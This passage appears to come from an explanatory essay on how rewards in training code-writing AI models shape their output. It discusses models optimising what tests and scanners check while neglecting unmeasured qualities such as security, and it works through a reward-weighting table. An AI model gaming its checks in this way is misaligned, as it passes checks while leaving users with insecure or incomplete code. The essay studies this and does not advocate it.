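- Scanners can detect log injection as well as SQL injection, but in Veracode's tests models usually introduced the first and avoided the second.

Given the Veracode result, the hypothesis has to be about what developers reward, which may be much less than what they could check automatically. The first two findings no longer contradict this version, because Anthropic may have rewarded readable code and honest summaries through raters or rubrics. But outsiders can't see the rewards, so the hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact.

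A rival explanation is that tasks with good tests tend to have complete descriptions, since nobody can write a fair test for an unstated requirement. Lee's experiment with reworded requests showed that missing information alone lowers success, and it would also hinder a human engineer given the same request.

Yao's comparison still strongly supports the narrower claim that training on a check improves what the check measures and can damage qualities it ignores. The experiment changed only the reward, so there is little doubt about the cause. The same process could plausibly explain the weaknesses of the large commercial models, but only their developers have the data to test this.

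### What people still supply

People still decide what counts as a correct answer. Before training, Dou and colleagues had to remove or repair faulty problems by hand, including some whose official solutions did not run. A model can write tests and specifications for proofs, but both can contain its misunderstandings.

Maintainers supply criteria that aren't built into any tool, as they did for FrontierCode's rubrics. Review comments provide the same knowledge with less effort. For example, "we already have a function for this" could become a rubric item for the next round of training.

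People also choose how much each quality is worth. *SecureCodeRL* multiplies the share of tests passed by 0.6 and the security score by 0.4, then adds the two. That produces this ranking:

| Program | Share of tests passed | Security score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Half works and is secure | 50% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Works and has the worst security score | 100% | 0 | 0.6 |
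| Empty | 0% | 1 | 0.4 |

With these weights, a model that can't write code that is both secure and correct learns to write secure programs that fail half their tests rather than working programs that an attacker could exploit. With a weight of 0.8 on passing tests and 0.2 on security, it would learn the opposite, because the working program would earn 0.8 and the secure one 0.6. The first model would probably suit banking software better, and the second would suit a hobby game.
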